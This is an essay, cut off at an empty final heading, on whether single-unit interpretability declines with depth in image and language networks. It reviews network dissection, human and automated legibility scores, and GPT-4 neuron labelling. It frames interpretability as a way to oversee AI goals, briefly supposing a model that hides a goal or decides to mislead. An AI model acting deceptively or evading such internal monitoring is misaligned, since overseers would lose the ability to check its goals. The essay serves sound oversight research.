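# Why interpretability may weaken at the most abstract and decision-relevant layers

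## What the question is and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A network is a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers don't choose these numbers individually, so reading the code doesn't reveal what the network has learned. A common method for finding out is to take one element of the network, collect the inputs that make it respond most, and describe what they share, such as a curved edge or a passage of French.

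People who want to use interpretability for safety want to know whether a system is pursuing its user's task or some other goal, and whether it represents a statement as false while asserting it. Reading one element at a time works tolerably for edges but may fail for these more abstract contents, because they form later in the network, where single elements may be harder to describe.

Neuroscientists debated this basic question first. In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) asked whether the activity of one individually meaningful cell represents an item, or whether only the pattern of activity across a population of cells is interpretable.

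### Units, layers and directions

A unit is an element of a network whose activity a researcher can record, whether an artificial neuron, a nerve cell, or a channel in an image network (a set of identical detectors spread across the picture). A unit's activation is the number it takes for a given input. Artificial networks arrange their units in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. A unit's depth is its position in the sequence of layers.

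Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer adds an update to that list (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*). After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The "neurons" that researchers label in these models usually sit inside the layers and help compute the updates.

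Suppose a layer has only three units, and a researcher records them while the network processes three pictures of cats and three of dogs.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cat B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cat C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dog A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On every unit, one cat and one dog share an activation of 2, and another cat and dog share an activation of 3. The best rule based on one unit therefore sorts four of the six pictures correctly, compared with an average of three for guessing. The weighted sum in the last column sorts all six correctly. Units 1 and 2 average 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and unit 3 averages 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. The sum combines these small differences, while the other variation cancels out.

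The weights 1, 1 and −1 define a direction, which is a fixed weighting of all the units in a layer that turns the layer's activity into one number. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to find such weights from labelled examples. Real layers have thousands of units, and with that many weights to adjust, some direction will separate almost any two small sets of inputs. A probe's success is therefore informative only on inputs that weren't used to train it. Transformers also use directions to produce their output. The final step rescales the last layer's residual stream, then computes a weighted sum of the whole stream for each word in the vocabulary.

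### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A local code represents each item with its own unit or set of identical units. The standard example is the neuroscientists' "grandmother cell", which would respond only to one's grandmother. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare a local code to a computer keyboard without the Shift and Control keys, where each key stands for one character. They point out that several cells can represent the same item, as long as no cell helps represent two items.

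A distributed code represents each thing as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example with three neurons, in which 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Someone watching only neuron 1 would see it respond to cats and chairs, and would struggle to say what the two have in common. Interpretability researchers call an artificial unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists say a cell has mixed selectivity when it responds to combinations of several variables, such as a particular picture during a particular task. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) treats polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as an issue common to both fields. The terms differ slightly, because a cell with mixed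 selectivity may follow an orderly rule over related variables.

Sparse codes lie between local and dense codes. Each thing activates only a small fraction of the units, and those units may also help represent other things. Capacity is one reason a network might use such a code. With 100 units that are either on or off, a local code can represent 100 things. A sparse code that switches on exactly five units at a time can represent about 75 million, and a dense code that allows every combination can represent 2<sup>100</sup>, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. But decoding a dense pattern requires looking at all the units, and two patterns present at once tend to blur together.

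A sparse code is not necessarily readable. Földiák compares two hypothetical codes of equal sparseness, one that assigns each item a random handful of units and one in which every unit stands for a meaningful feature of the item. Only the units of the second code would mean anything on inspection. Measuring how many units are active therefore cannot show whether a person could describe them, which has to be tested separately. From here on, a legible unit is one whose activity can be predicted well from a short description, for weak and middling responses as well as the strongest. The definition includes weaker responses because units are usually judged by their strongest ones. A unit whose twenty strongest responses are all to dogs may respond at half strength to carpets, car seats and bread, and "dog detector" would then describe a small part of what it does.

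### Three levels of reading

In the unit-level method, a researcher interprets the network's own units one at a time. For the three-unit layer described above, this would produce three unhelpful labels.

A researcher can also replace the units with a better list of features and interpret those one at a time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained model that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, each with its own direction. An SAE on the three-unit layer might list the direction 1, 1, −1 among its features, and a person who looked at the pictures that activate it would label it "cat". Researchers use such tools because a layer can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability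 Needs a Logic of Inference* that a set of learned features is only one possible decomposition of a layer's activity.

A researcher can also work with the joint activity directly, by fitting a probe for a property, studying the shape the activity forms across many inputs, or pushing the activity along a direction and watching how the behaviour changes. He et al. describe representation engineering, which locates and edits a model's internal representation of a whole concept, as a top-down approach of this kind.

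Probes and SAEs are both population-level methods because they read many units together. But the last step of SAE work is for a person or a model to attach a short label to one feature, and that label can fail in the same way as a neuron's. Poor SAE labels in some layer therefore do not show whether a probe could read that layer. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice among neurons, features, circuits and populations as a hypothesis to test for each phenomenon, since a readable result at one level does not show that the network organises its computation there.

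### Depth, abstraction and decision relevance

The usual statement of the worry conflates depth, abstraction and decision relevance. Depth is a layer's position in the network. Abstraction concerns content, and a representation is abstract to the extent that it stays the same when the surface of the input changes, as "a refusal" stays the same across wordings and languages. Decision relevance is how much the output depends on the activity being examined.

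In an image classifier, depth, abstraction and relevance to the decision increase roughly together. Hu and colleagues describe early visualisation studies in which the layers progressed from simple visual features to more complex patterns. The network's final output is the name of an object, which is both its decision and the most abstract thing it computes about the image.

Language models depart from this pattern because their output is a particular word. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark studied eight models in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) and proposed four stages. Early layers assemble word fragments into words and names. Layers up to about the halfway point build increasingly abstract features but make little progress towards a prediction. Later layers convert those features into candidates for the next word, and the last layers sharpen the choice. They describe the boundaries between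 stages as fuzzy.

Later work fits this outline. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used each layer's activity as the input to 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, studied six language models and found that the next word became steadily easier to predict from a layer's activity through to the last layer, but the layer that best matched brain recordings from people listening to stories was 40 to 70 percent of the way through. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews work which found that, in multilingual models, the similarity between different languages' representations grows until about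 three quarters of the depth and then declines. These three results use different indirect measures of abstraction, all of which peak before the last layer.

The turn towards output also appears in learned features. In Gemma-3-4B, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) counts about 1,500 SAE features tied to the content of the next word at layer 17 and 3,500 by layer 24. In eight models of up to 32 billion parameters, Lombardo and colleagues found that the winning word takes its output form in roughly the last fifth of the layers. The division between phases is not clean, however, because they also found that a learned linear map applied to the first layer already ranks the eventual word first about 20 percent of the time, out of some 100,000 candidates. The information that will settle the output is therefore partly present from the start, in a form that the model's own final readout cannot use.

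"Decision" can also mean two things here. One is the choice of the next word, for which a language model's last layers matter most. The other is a broader choice, such as a decision to mislead someone, which would span many words. Whatever represents it would have to persist, or form again, across all of them. This broader sense is the one that matters for oversight, and it makes the middle layers at least as relevant as the last ones.

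Brains separate the properties by region. *The Interplay of Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Memory-Based Decision Making* (Weilbächer and Gluth, 2016) reviews evidence that links memory for events with the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, and choices about value with a region at the front of the brain. A person deciding whether a face is familiar must compare the strength of the memory with a threshold for answering yes. In *Criterion-selective neurons in the human medial frontal cortex track decision thresholds*, Layher, Skelin and colleagues (2026) recorded single cells in frontal and temporal regions to test whether the brain represents that threshold separately from memory strength. The regions also work together. In *Flexible recruitment of memory-based choice representations by human medial-frontal cortex*, Minxha and colleagues found that frontal cells fired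 in step with electrical rhythms in the temporal lobe when a choice required memory.

The division of labour between brain areas is not strict either. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* reports that when patients chose between immediate and delayed options, the activity of 96 percent of recorded cells in the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) predicted the choice in advance, as did that of 68 percent of cells in the hippocampus, which is usually labelled a memory area.

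A layer can carry information that is not relevant to the decision. Hu and colleagues emphasise that a property can be decodable from a layer even when nothing downstream uses it. The standard way to check whether a model uses the information is to intervene. One such intervention is ablation, which means switching off a component or fixing its activity to see what changes. Lad and colleagues, for instance, removed whole layers and passed the running total unchanged to the next layer.

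### The four premises

With these terms the worry becomes an argument with four premises.

1. Abstract content and goals form at later stages of processing.
2. Single units at those stages are less legible than units at earlier ones.
3. Anyone who oversees a system's goals has to read those stages.
4. Population-level methods can read them where unit-level methods cannot.

If all four claims are true, overseeing a model's goals requires methods that read many units together. Any one of the claims could be false even if the others are true, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

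Researchers test whether abstract content forms late by fitting probes to each layer of a model and by comparing recordings from different brain areas. For language models, "late" has to mean "after the early layers", because the final layers shift towards predicting the next word. Goals are a harder case than concepts because a system might have a stable tendency that is stored in its weights and never appears as a distinct pattern of activity, in which case there would be no stage at which to read it.

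Measuring legibility requires writing a description of a unit, using it to predict the unit's responses to new inputs, scoring the predictions, and comparing scores across layers. Recordings from single nerve cells provide a rough counterpart, but Földiák describes a bias in them. Experimenters have limited time and move on when they cannot find what a cell responds to, so the cells that are hardest to describe tend to be left out of the record. Mathematics can explain why a network with more features than units would mix those features, but whether the mixing gets worse with depth has to be measured.

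The claim that overseers must read those stages rests partly on experiments that remove or stimulate units, because there is little point in overseeing activity that doesn't affect behaviour. These experiments can show that a component affects behaviour, but not what the component does. The claim also depends on whether overseers could learn a system's goals just by watching its actions or reading the reasoning it writes out. If they could, they would not need to read the middle layers. Experiments on units cannot settle that question.

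The best evidence on the last premise comes from models in which researchers have planted a goal, because they know the right answer. The next best comes from experience with deployed models, where they do not know it. A fair test gives both kinds of method the same model and the same question, and accounts for what each method needs in advance. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so it can find only what someone thought to look for, while a person browsing units or learned features may find a goal that nobody suspected.

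## How legible single units are at each depth in image networks

Image networks are convenient for testing the premise that single units become less legible with depth. People can quickly judge whether the pictures that activate a unit have anything in common, and a classifier's layers run in a known order from pixels to the name of an object or scene. Most of the networks below are convolutional, so a unit is a channel, and its activity forms a coarse map of where in the picture it responded.

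In some studies legibility rises with depth, in others it stays flat, and by one index, units mix more meanings near the output. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure legibility.

### Scoring a unit

One way is to measure how well a unit's responses overlap with concepts that people have already labelled. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of image positions, and they treated everything above that level as the unit's region. The score for a concept compares this region with the concept's own:

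overlap = area inside both regions ÷ area inside at least one of them

A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best concept scored above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions need to share only about 8 percent of their area to exceed it. Moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

A unit gets a poor overlap score if it responds to something that isn't on the list, however simple that thing is. A unit that responds to several things gets a label only for its best match. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, shows a unit that activates on both white ellipsoids and jets, which a single label would hide. The 0.5 percent cut-off also discards the weak and middling responses that a description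 of a legible unit has to predict.

Another way to measure legibility is to ask people to predict what a unit will do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine at the opposite extreme. Participants then saw two new pictures and chose the one that they thought activates the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. This test doesn't require a list of concepts, and participants don't have to describe what the pictures share.

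In one test of legibility, people see example images for a unit and predict which of two new pictures strongly activates it. This test has a weakness that probably grows with depth. If a unit responds to fish scales, the strongly activating picture will show a fish and the other perhaps a dog, so a participant can answer correctly by matching fish with fish, without knowing whether the unit detects scales, fins or water. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues identified this confound in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026) and expected it to be worse in later layers, where units are more specific to certain classes of object. Human prediction scores may therefore overstate how legible deep units are.

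Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of one older network would cost about $25,000. The third option is to score units with a program. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a model of how similar two images look to people. The program compares each new picture with both sets of reference pictures and computes the probability of a correct choice. On units that people had already scored, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.80. Noise in the human scores would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Another 236 participants confirmed its ratings of units it had scored as very easy or very hard. Like people, the program can match two pictures of fish because they look alike, whatever the unit detects.

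*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) automates a different judgement, whether a unit has several meanings. The program collects the 50 image patches that activate a unit most and sorts them into between two and five groups. It then multiplies three scores: how far apart the groups are, how well they match the dataset's class labels, and how clearly each group fits one phrase rather than another. A high value means that the unit's strongest inputs fall into distinct groups that people could name. A low value doesn't mean that the unit is legible, because a unit whose strongest inputs are a jumble that nobody could name also gets a low value.

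### Named concepts in an early network

The best-known counts of interpretable units by layer come from AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three layers of another type. The version used was trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories of scene, and not on the object categories of ImageNet like the more familiar version. The counts come from human raters rather than the overlap score. In earlier work, raters wrote short descriptions of the patches that most activated each unit, and a unit counted as interpretable if other raters accepted its description. Bau and colleagues then asked raters whether the label from their own automatic method fitted the same units.

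| Layer | Interpretable units | Share | Automatic label fits (of those) | Colour or texture units | Object, part or scene units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% | 98 | 26 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% | 108 | 137 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% | 91 | 158 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% | 35 | 151 |

After a dip at the second layer, the share rises to about three quarters, the opposite of what we would expect if interpretability weakened with depth. The automatic labels improve even faster. Multiplying the two percentages shows that raters accepted the automatic label for about 22 percent of all units in the first layer and 54 percent in the fifth. People also agreed with one another most at the fifth layer, where a second group of raters endorsed 91 percent of the human descriptions.

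This rise is partly due to the low scores of early layers, whose features are harder to name. The first layer of an image network mostly responds to edges and patches of colour, which are simple but awkward to describe, and the concept list contained 584 objects but only 47 textures and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that these colours and textures were good labels for only a minority of first-layer units. The fifth-layer result is harder to attribute to the choice of concepts, since a unit that reliably highlights lamps or cars is legible at least in its strongest responses.

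AlexNet has three more layers after the fifth, but the overlap method, as Bau and colleagues designed it, covers only convolutional units and so leaves those layers out. Although the network's task was to name scenes, only 21 of the 256 units in the fifth layer had descriptions that referred to scenes. Most of the legible units responded to objects, such as a bed, that help the network identify a scene, such as a bedroom. The counts therefore show legible units at a middle level of abstraction, somewhat before the network produces its answer.

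The general pattern also appears in networks newer and deeper than AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues used the overlap method to score selected layers of three such networks, and each had more object and scene detectors at its higher layers. The deeper networks also had more distinct detectors in their last convolutional layer, although that count partly reflects the number of units available. Tripling the width of AlexNet's fifth layer, from 256 to 768 units, produced many more distinct detectors with almost no change in accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few more.

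### Units compared with random mixtures

Single units might be no more legible than other directions through a layer's activity. If the layer encodes many nameable things, almost any direction might look meaningful to someone who inspected the pictures at its extremes. An earlier group of researchers reported finding no difference between high-level units and random combinations of them. If they were right, we could learn little from a unit's label about how the network organises its activity.

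Bau and colleagues tested whether most directions are meaningful by rotating the activity of AlexNet's fifth layer, which replaces each of the 256 units with a random weighted mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because its inverse recovers the original activity exactly, and later layers could in principle work equally well from either version. If most directions were meaningful, the number of distinct concepts with a detector should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80 percent. Partial rotations gave intermediate results, with fewer detectors the larger the rotation.

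Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the rotated layer was still useful by freezing the lower part of an AlexNet and retraining the layers above it, with and without the rotation. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without. They repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

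This is good evidence that training aligns some meaningful content with individual units. It also shows that a network can perform well without this alignment, and that small changes in training can weaken the alignment. Adding batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each layer's activity, sharply reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed at about 50 percent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its activity during training.

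However, this comparison is only with random mixtures, which are a weak baseline. In the three-unit layer of cats and dogs described earlier, the weights 1, 1 and −1 sort the pictures perfectly, but a random weighting would almost never match them. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) raises a similar objection, citing evidence that networks learn distributed codes. Single units can be more legible than random directions and still be less legible than directions found by deliberate search.

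### Predicting responses at each depth

In a 2023 human study of more modern networks, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled 767 units from nine models and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed attention checks. On the easiest items, where the new pictures came from the extremes of a unit's range, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. If people either recognised the right picture or guessed, they recognised it on about 60 percent of trials.

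They then made the task slightly harder on two of the models. They kept the same reference pictures but took the new pictures from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and then from the 95th and 85th. Accuracy fell steeply at the first step, and it fell almost to chance when the reference pictures were synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as much as possible. Units that people had found easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

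Pictures from lower in a unit's activation range may belong to another of its functions, which the reference pictures didn't illustrate. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the activations form a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the top, but a unit that responds fully to dogs and half as strongly to carpets could produce a smooth hump too. If the unit does have another function lower in its range, a label based on its strongest responses has missed it. If a description should also predict weaker responses, many units in these two networks are less legible than their scores on the easy task suggest. The main problem may be that few units were fully legible at any depth, rather than that legibility declines with depth.

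Seven of the nine models showed no substantial relationship between a layer's position and its score. In the other two, both CLIP models, which learn by matching images with their captions, later layers were clearly more legible. The sample was small enough that a modest trend in the seven could easily have gone unnoticed. In one network, about 80 units were spread over 43 layers, so each layer's average was based on roughly two units.

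The automated score removed that limitation. In their 2024 follow-up, Zimmermann and colleagues applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models and averaged the results by relative depth. For most types of layer, the average score starts high, falls over the first fifth of the network, rises steadily, and then drops again in the last tenth. These averages vary by only about a tenth of the scale. Their correlation with depth is positive, at about 0.8, for all but one type of layer. Each average covers many layers, so individual layers vary much more than these correlations suggest.

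Units become easier to interpret through most of an image network's depth, contrary to the worry, but harder to interpret in the last tenth. It is unclear how strongly that final drop supports the worry. The program scores units by whether their pictures look alike, and a unit that responded to something abstract, such as places where people eat, might respond most strongly to pictures that share a meaning but don't look much alike. Such a unit would score badly without being hard to describe. The averages also use pictures from the extremes of each unit's range and leave out every model's first and last layers.

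The follow-up also found that more accurate models tended to have less legible units, with a correlation of around −0.5. In one network tracked through 100 rounds of training, legibility rose sharply in the first round, mostly in the later layers, and then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers guess that the network begins with simple detectors for things like colour and gradually replaces them with more complex ones. If they are right, legibility falls as a network becomes more capable. This trend is different from the one with depth, and perhaps more worrying for oversight.

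### Mixed meanings near the output

The clearest contrary measurement comes from Gupta and Kumar's index. They used it to compare the last two of the four stages of layers in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The typical unit in the final stage had a higher index than three quarters of the units in the stage before. High-scoring units in the earlier stage tended to respond to textures and simple patterns, such as fur or latticework, while those in the final stage responded to things like dog faces and car wheels.

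They also tested whether the groups affected the units' activations. For each of ten high-scoring units, they replaced the patch that activated the unit most with another patch from the same group, and the unit's activation went up. A patch from a different group lowered it. This suggests that the groups capture something the units are sensitive to, but the lower activation also means that the unit didn't respond equally to its supposed meanings.

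The depth result is tentative, partly because it compares only two stages of one network. One of the index's three components also rewards agreement with class labels, and content near a classifier's output is closer to those labels, so the index could rise without any increase in mixing. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per unit instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only about 0.4, and replacing the model that matches groups to phrases gave a correlation of about 0.2 for the component that depends on it.

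A more basic problem is the baseline for how separate the groups are. Gupta and Kumar compare each unit's groups with those in a randomly rotated copy of the same data, reasoning that rotation destroys any real structure. But rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged, so the groups in the copy should be exactly as separate as in the original. Yet they report an almost perfect separation between real and rotated data, which must come from something other than the rotation.

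Colin and colleagues compared units with directions found by a deliberate search, a comparison the rotation test left out. They took 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from the older VGG16. For each unit, they gathered the 300 pictures that activated it most and fitted ten directions to the activity of its whole layer on those pictures. The fitting method rewrites the activity as a sum of a few patterns with no negative values. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 pictures. Participants then did the two-choice task for either the units or the directions. One of the three experiments included a control to make it harder to succeed just by matching classes.

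Across the experiments, the 481 participants did better with the learned directions than with single units, and the advantage grew with depth. This could support the worry that interpretability weakens in deeper layers, but the gap could also have widened because the directions became more legible. Scores for single units in the final stage of ResNet-50 were much lower in the experiment that controlled for class matching than in the one that didn't, which suggests that class matching had inflated their scores. Overall, the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. The comparison between directions and units also somewhat favours the directions, since the researchers picked one direction out of ten for each unit, while the units were an unselected sample.

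In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used the automated score to compare one layer's original units with the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder, and found no systematic difference. This differs from the earlier result but doesn't directly contradict it, because the two comparisons used different ways of finding directions and the automated one didn't control for class matching. Still, the advantage of learned directions in image networks seems to depend on the method used to find them.

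Units in a face-recognition network can be informative without being legible. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) examined the 512 units at the top of such a network, using 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people. They discarded units at random and measured how well the responses of the remaining ones could be used to identify whether two pictures showed the same person. The score is the probability that these responses are more similar for a matching pair than for a non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 and 0.72 with two.

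Every unit carried information about identity. Differences between people accounted for 69 percent of the variation in a typical unit's response, and the units were nearly uncorrelated, so each added information the others didn't. But these results don't show what a unit responds to. Its activation is higher for some of the 3,531 people than for others, with no evident rule. Parde and colleagues note a similar problem with calling a nerve cell "face-selective", which may be accurate but doesn't specify which features of a face the cell encodes.

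Individual units carried much less information about other properties. Sex accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in a typical unit, and the angle of the head for even less. But all the units together classified sex correctly 91 percent of the time and estimated the angle to within about 7 degrees. Accurate estimates of the angle required nearly half of the units, and estimates from 32 units were no better than chance. Identity, sex and angle were mixed together in every unit, but they separated into largely different sets of directions when Parde and colleagues looked for the directions along which the whole layer's activity varied most.

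Because the study covered only the top layer, it can't show that units became harder to read with depth. It does show that the final layer of a capable network can consist of units that are hard to describe, even when directions through the same activity are readable. Other face networks may differ. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* reports identity-selective units in another network. A subset whose responses to certain people stood out from their average response was especially good at telling faces apart. A unit that responds distinctively to a few people is easier to label than one whose response varies smoothly over thousands of faces, although the label would still have to cover its responses to everyone else.

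### Where the disagreement comes from

What the two scores measure explains some of the conflict. A unit that responds to dog faces and car wheels can pass the overlap test as a dog detector and also get a high value on Gupta and Kumar's index, because it has two nameable groups. Both scores can therefore rise with depth in the same network. Early units that respond to unnamed textures would score low on both. The two methods largely support the same conclusion, that later units respond to things people have words for, but they differ on whether a unit that responds to two such things counts as a success or a failure.

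The vocabularies push the results in the same direction. Gupta and Kumar's phrases came from 200 class names and 67 general concepts, and Bau and colleagues' list was also mostly objects. The two-choice task uses no vocabulary, and it is the test in which human participants' results showed no trend for most models. I would not read too much into this from the human sample alone, but the automated version, which tested far more units, found only a small overall rise.

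The choice of layers also affects the trend a study finds. The fifth of AlexNet's eight layers falls in the long stretch where the automated score rises. ResNet-50's final stage contains the last three of its sixteen blocks, including the last tenth of the network, where the score drops. Researchers who sampled one network at these two depths could report opposite trends, both accurate for the layers they measured.

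Networks also differ in how they are trained, which may limit how far these results extend. Classifiers learn to output names that people chose, which pushes their later layers towards content that people can name. Zhou and colleagues also examined networks trained without such labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images or by restoring colour to grey photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to write captions, by contrast, had many object detectors in its last convolutional layer.

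This might also explain why the two CLIP models became more legible with depth, since captions are full of names. Zimmermann and colleagues instead suggest that the cause is the amount of training data. The CLIP models were trained on 400 million images, and the same architectures trained on ImageNet saw about one million. Because the two groups differed in both captions and amount of data, comparing them cannot separate the two explanations.

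## How legible neurons and learned features are at each depth in language models

In image networks, the trend with depth depended heavily on how researchers scored the units. A simpler and better-known result comes from a 2023 study of language models, in which automatically written descriptions of neurons became less accurate with depth. This seems to directly support the worry that interpretability weakens in deeper layers, but newer work suggests that much of the decline came from poor descriptions rather than from the neurons.

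### Using language models to label neurons

A language model contains too many neurons for people to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore used GPT-4, then the strongest model available, to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is a much smaller model, with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picked out the 20 on which a given neuron was most active. GPT-4 saw these passages together with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or word fragment), and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4 then received only the description and some test passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The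 score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations:

score = covariance of predicted and true activations ÷ (standard deviation of predicted × standard deviation of true)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means they are no better than a constant guess. Squaring the score gives the share of the neuron's variation that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent and a score of 0.15 to about 2 percent.

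Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample of passages may contain hardly any activity to predict. The researchers therefore also computed a more lenient score on a mix of random passages and those that activate the neuron most. In a stricter test, they replaced the real activations inside GPT-2 XL with the predicted ones. A description passes if this changes the model's output much less than holding the neuron at its average activation would. Because this test took a lot of compute, they relied mostly on the correlation.

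In its summary of the study, OpenAI reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8, and most of these were not very interesting. Scores fell with depth, and fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models. OpenAI suggested the two findings might be linked, because later layers may be harder to explain.

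Scores were also low before the late layers. At layer 10, about a fifth of the way through the model, neurons averaged 0.147 even on the forgiving test. The researchers then searched that layer for directions (weighted sums of neurons) that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the weights so that the direction's activity fitted the description better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of neurons. This was early evidence that weighted sums can be readable even in a layer whose individual neurons are hard to explain. But the search optimised the same score the researchers reported, so it could find directions that are easy to describe but that the model never uses.

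### What a good score leaves open

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4's descriptions two harder tests. They first checked whether each neuron was active on all text that refers to the described concept, and on no other text. They then intervened on the neuron to check whether the concept affects the model's behaviour through it. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague.

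Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, later showed another flaw in the correlation by re-examining 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. In the published data, each neuron's test set begins with the five passages that excited it most. Chen scored a rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else. The rule averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. GPT-4 cannot have used this rule, because it did not see the order of the passages. But the comparison shows that a predictor could outscore GPT-4 on average by knowing which passages excite a neuron, without knowing which words in them do so.

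Chen also gave the same descriptions to Jev, a newer commercial model that chooses among preset answers instead of writing text. Jev's average score was 0.197, which fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons. So GPT-4's descriptions carried some information, but a better predictor could not get much more out of them. If GPT-2 XL's neurons are more legible than their scores suggest, the descriptions probably lowered the scores more than GPT-4's predictions from them did.

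### Shared words and shared meanings

A neuron that responds to text about both lenders and riversides may seem polysemantic only because it responds to the word "bank", which can appear in both. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured this effect using 407 nouns and verbs with at least two dissimilar meanings. They compared neurons' activity at the target word across pairs of sentences that shared both the word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning (through a synonym), or neither. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activity was more similar when the sentences shared only the word than when they shared only the meaning.

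They express the difference as a ratio:

R = (similarity with only the word shared − similarity with only the meaning shared) ÷ (similarity with both shared − similarity with neither shared)

Their checks suggest that word and meaning contribute to the similarity almost independently. If so, R's numerator is the word's contribution minus the meaning's, and its denominator is the sum of the two, so the word's share of the total is (1 + R) ÷ 2. In the smallest version of GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, which lowers the word's share from about 87 percent to about 65 percent. In two models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, R starts at 0.91 and ends below 0.3. The fall isn't steady, since in the larger of the two, Llama 2 13B, R is 0.26 at layer 10 but 0.48 at layer 20.

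A neuron that responds to "bank" in every sense is easy to describe because its one trigger is a word, but a researcher who counts meanings will count it as mixed. Such counts exaggerate mixing most in the early layers, where this effect is largest, so correcting them would make the late layers look more mixed by comparison. The correction may not be large. When Ait Hou and Hwa made a deliberately conservative adjustment to a standard measure of polysemanticity in GPT-2, about 10 percent of the neurons it had flagged were no longer classed as polysemantic.

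### What a sparse autoencoder learns

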